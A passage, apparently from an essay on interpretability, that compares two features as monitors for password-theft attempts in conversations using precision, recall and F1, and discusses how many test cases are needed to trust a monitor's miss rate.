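| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that activate the feature | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
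| Harmless conversations that activate it | 2,000 | 0 |
| Precision of the label | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recall of the label | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The label describes Feature B much better, because everything that activates that feature is an attempt to steal passwords. But Feature B would miss ten attempts, while Feature A would miss only one. If the company has enough staff to read about 2,000 conversations, it should use Feature A despite its very low F1. It should still give Feature A a more accurate label, such as "mentions of passwords, including most attempts to steal them", if the 2,000 harmless conversations do mention passwords.

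Overall disagreement would be an even worse guide for the company than F1. Feature B differs from the label on only 10 conversations in a million, so it would pass under almost any limit on average disagreement despite missing half of the attempts. A monitor should be tested mainly on the rare inputs it is meant to catch, including borderline attempts. Stipulation is useful here because the company can decide in advance to count doubtful attempts and accept more false alarms as a result.

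Such a test also needs more cases than most evaluations of labels use. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough to decide whether a model can replace an annotator. But a monitor that misses 3 per cent of attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 100 in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 test cases without a miss.
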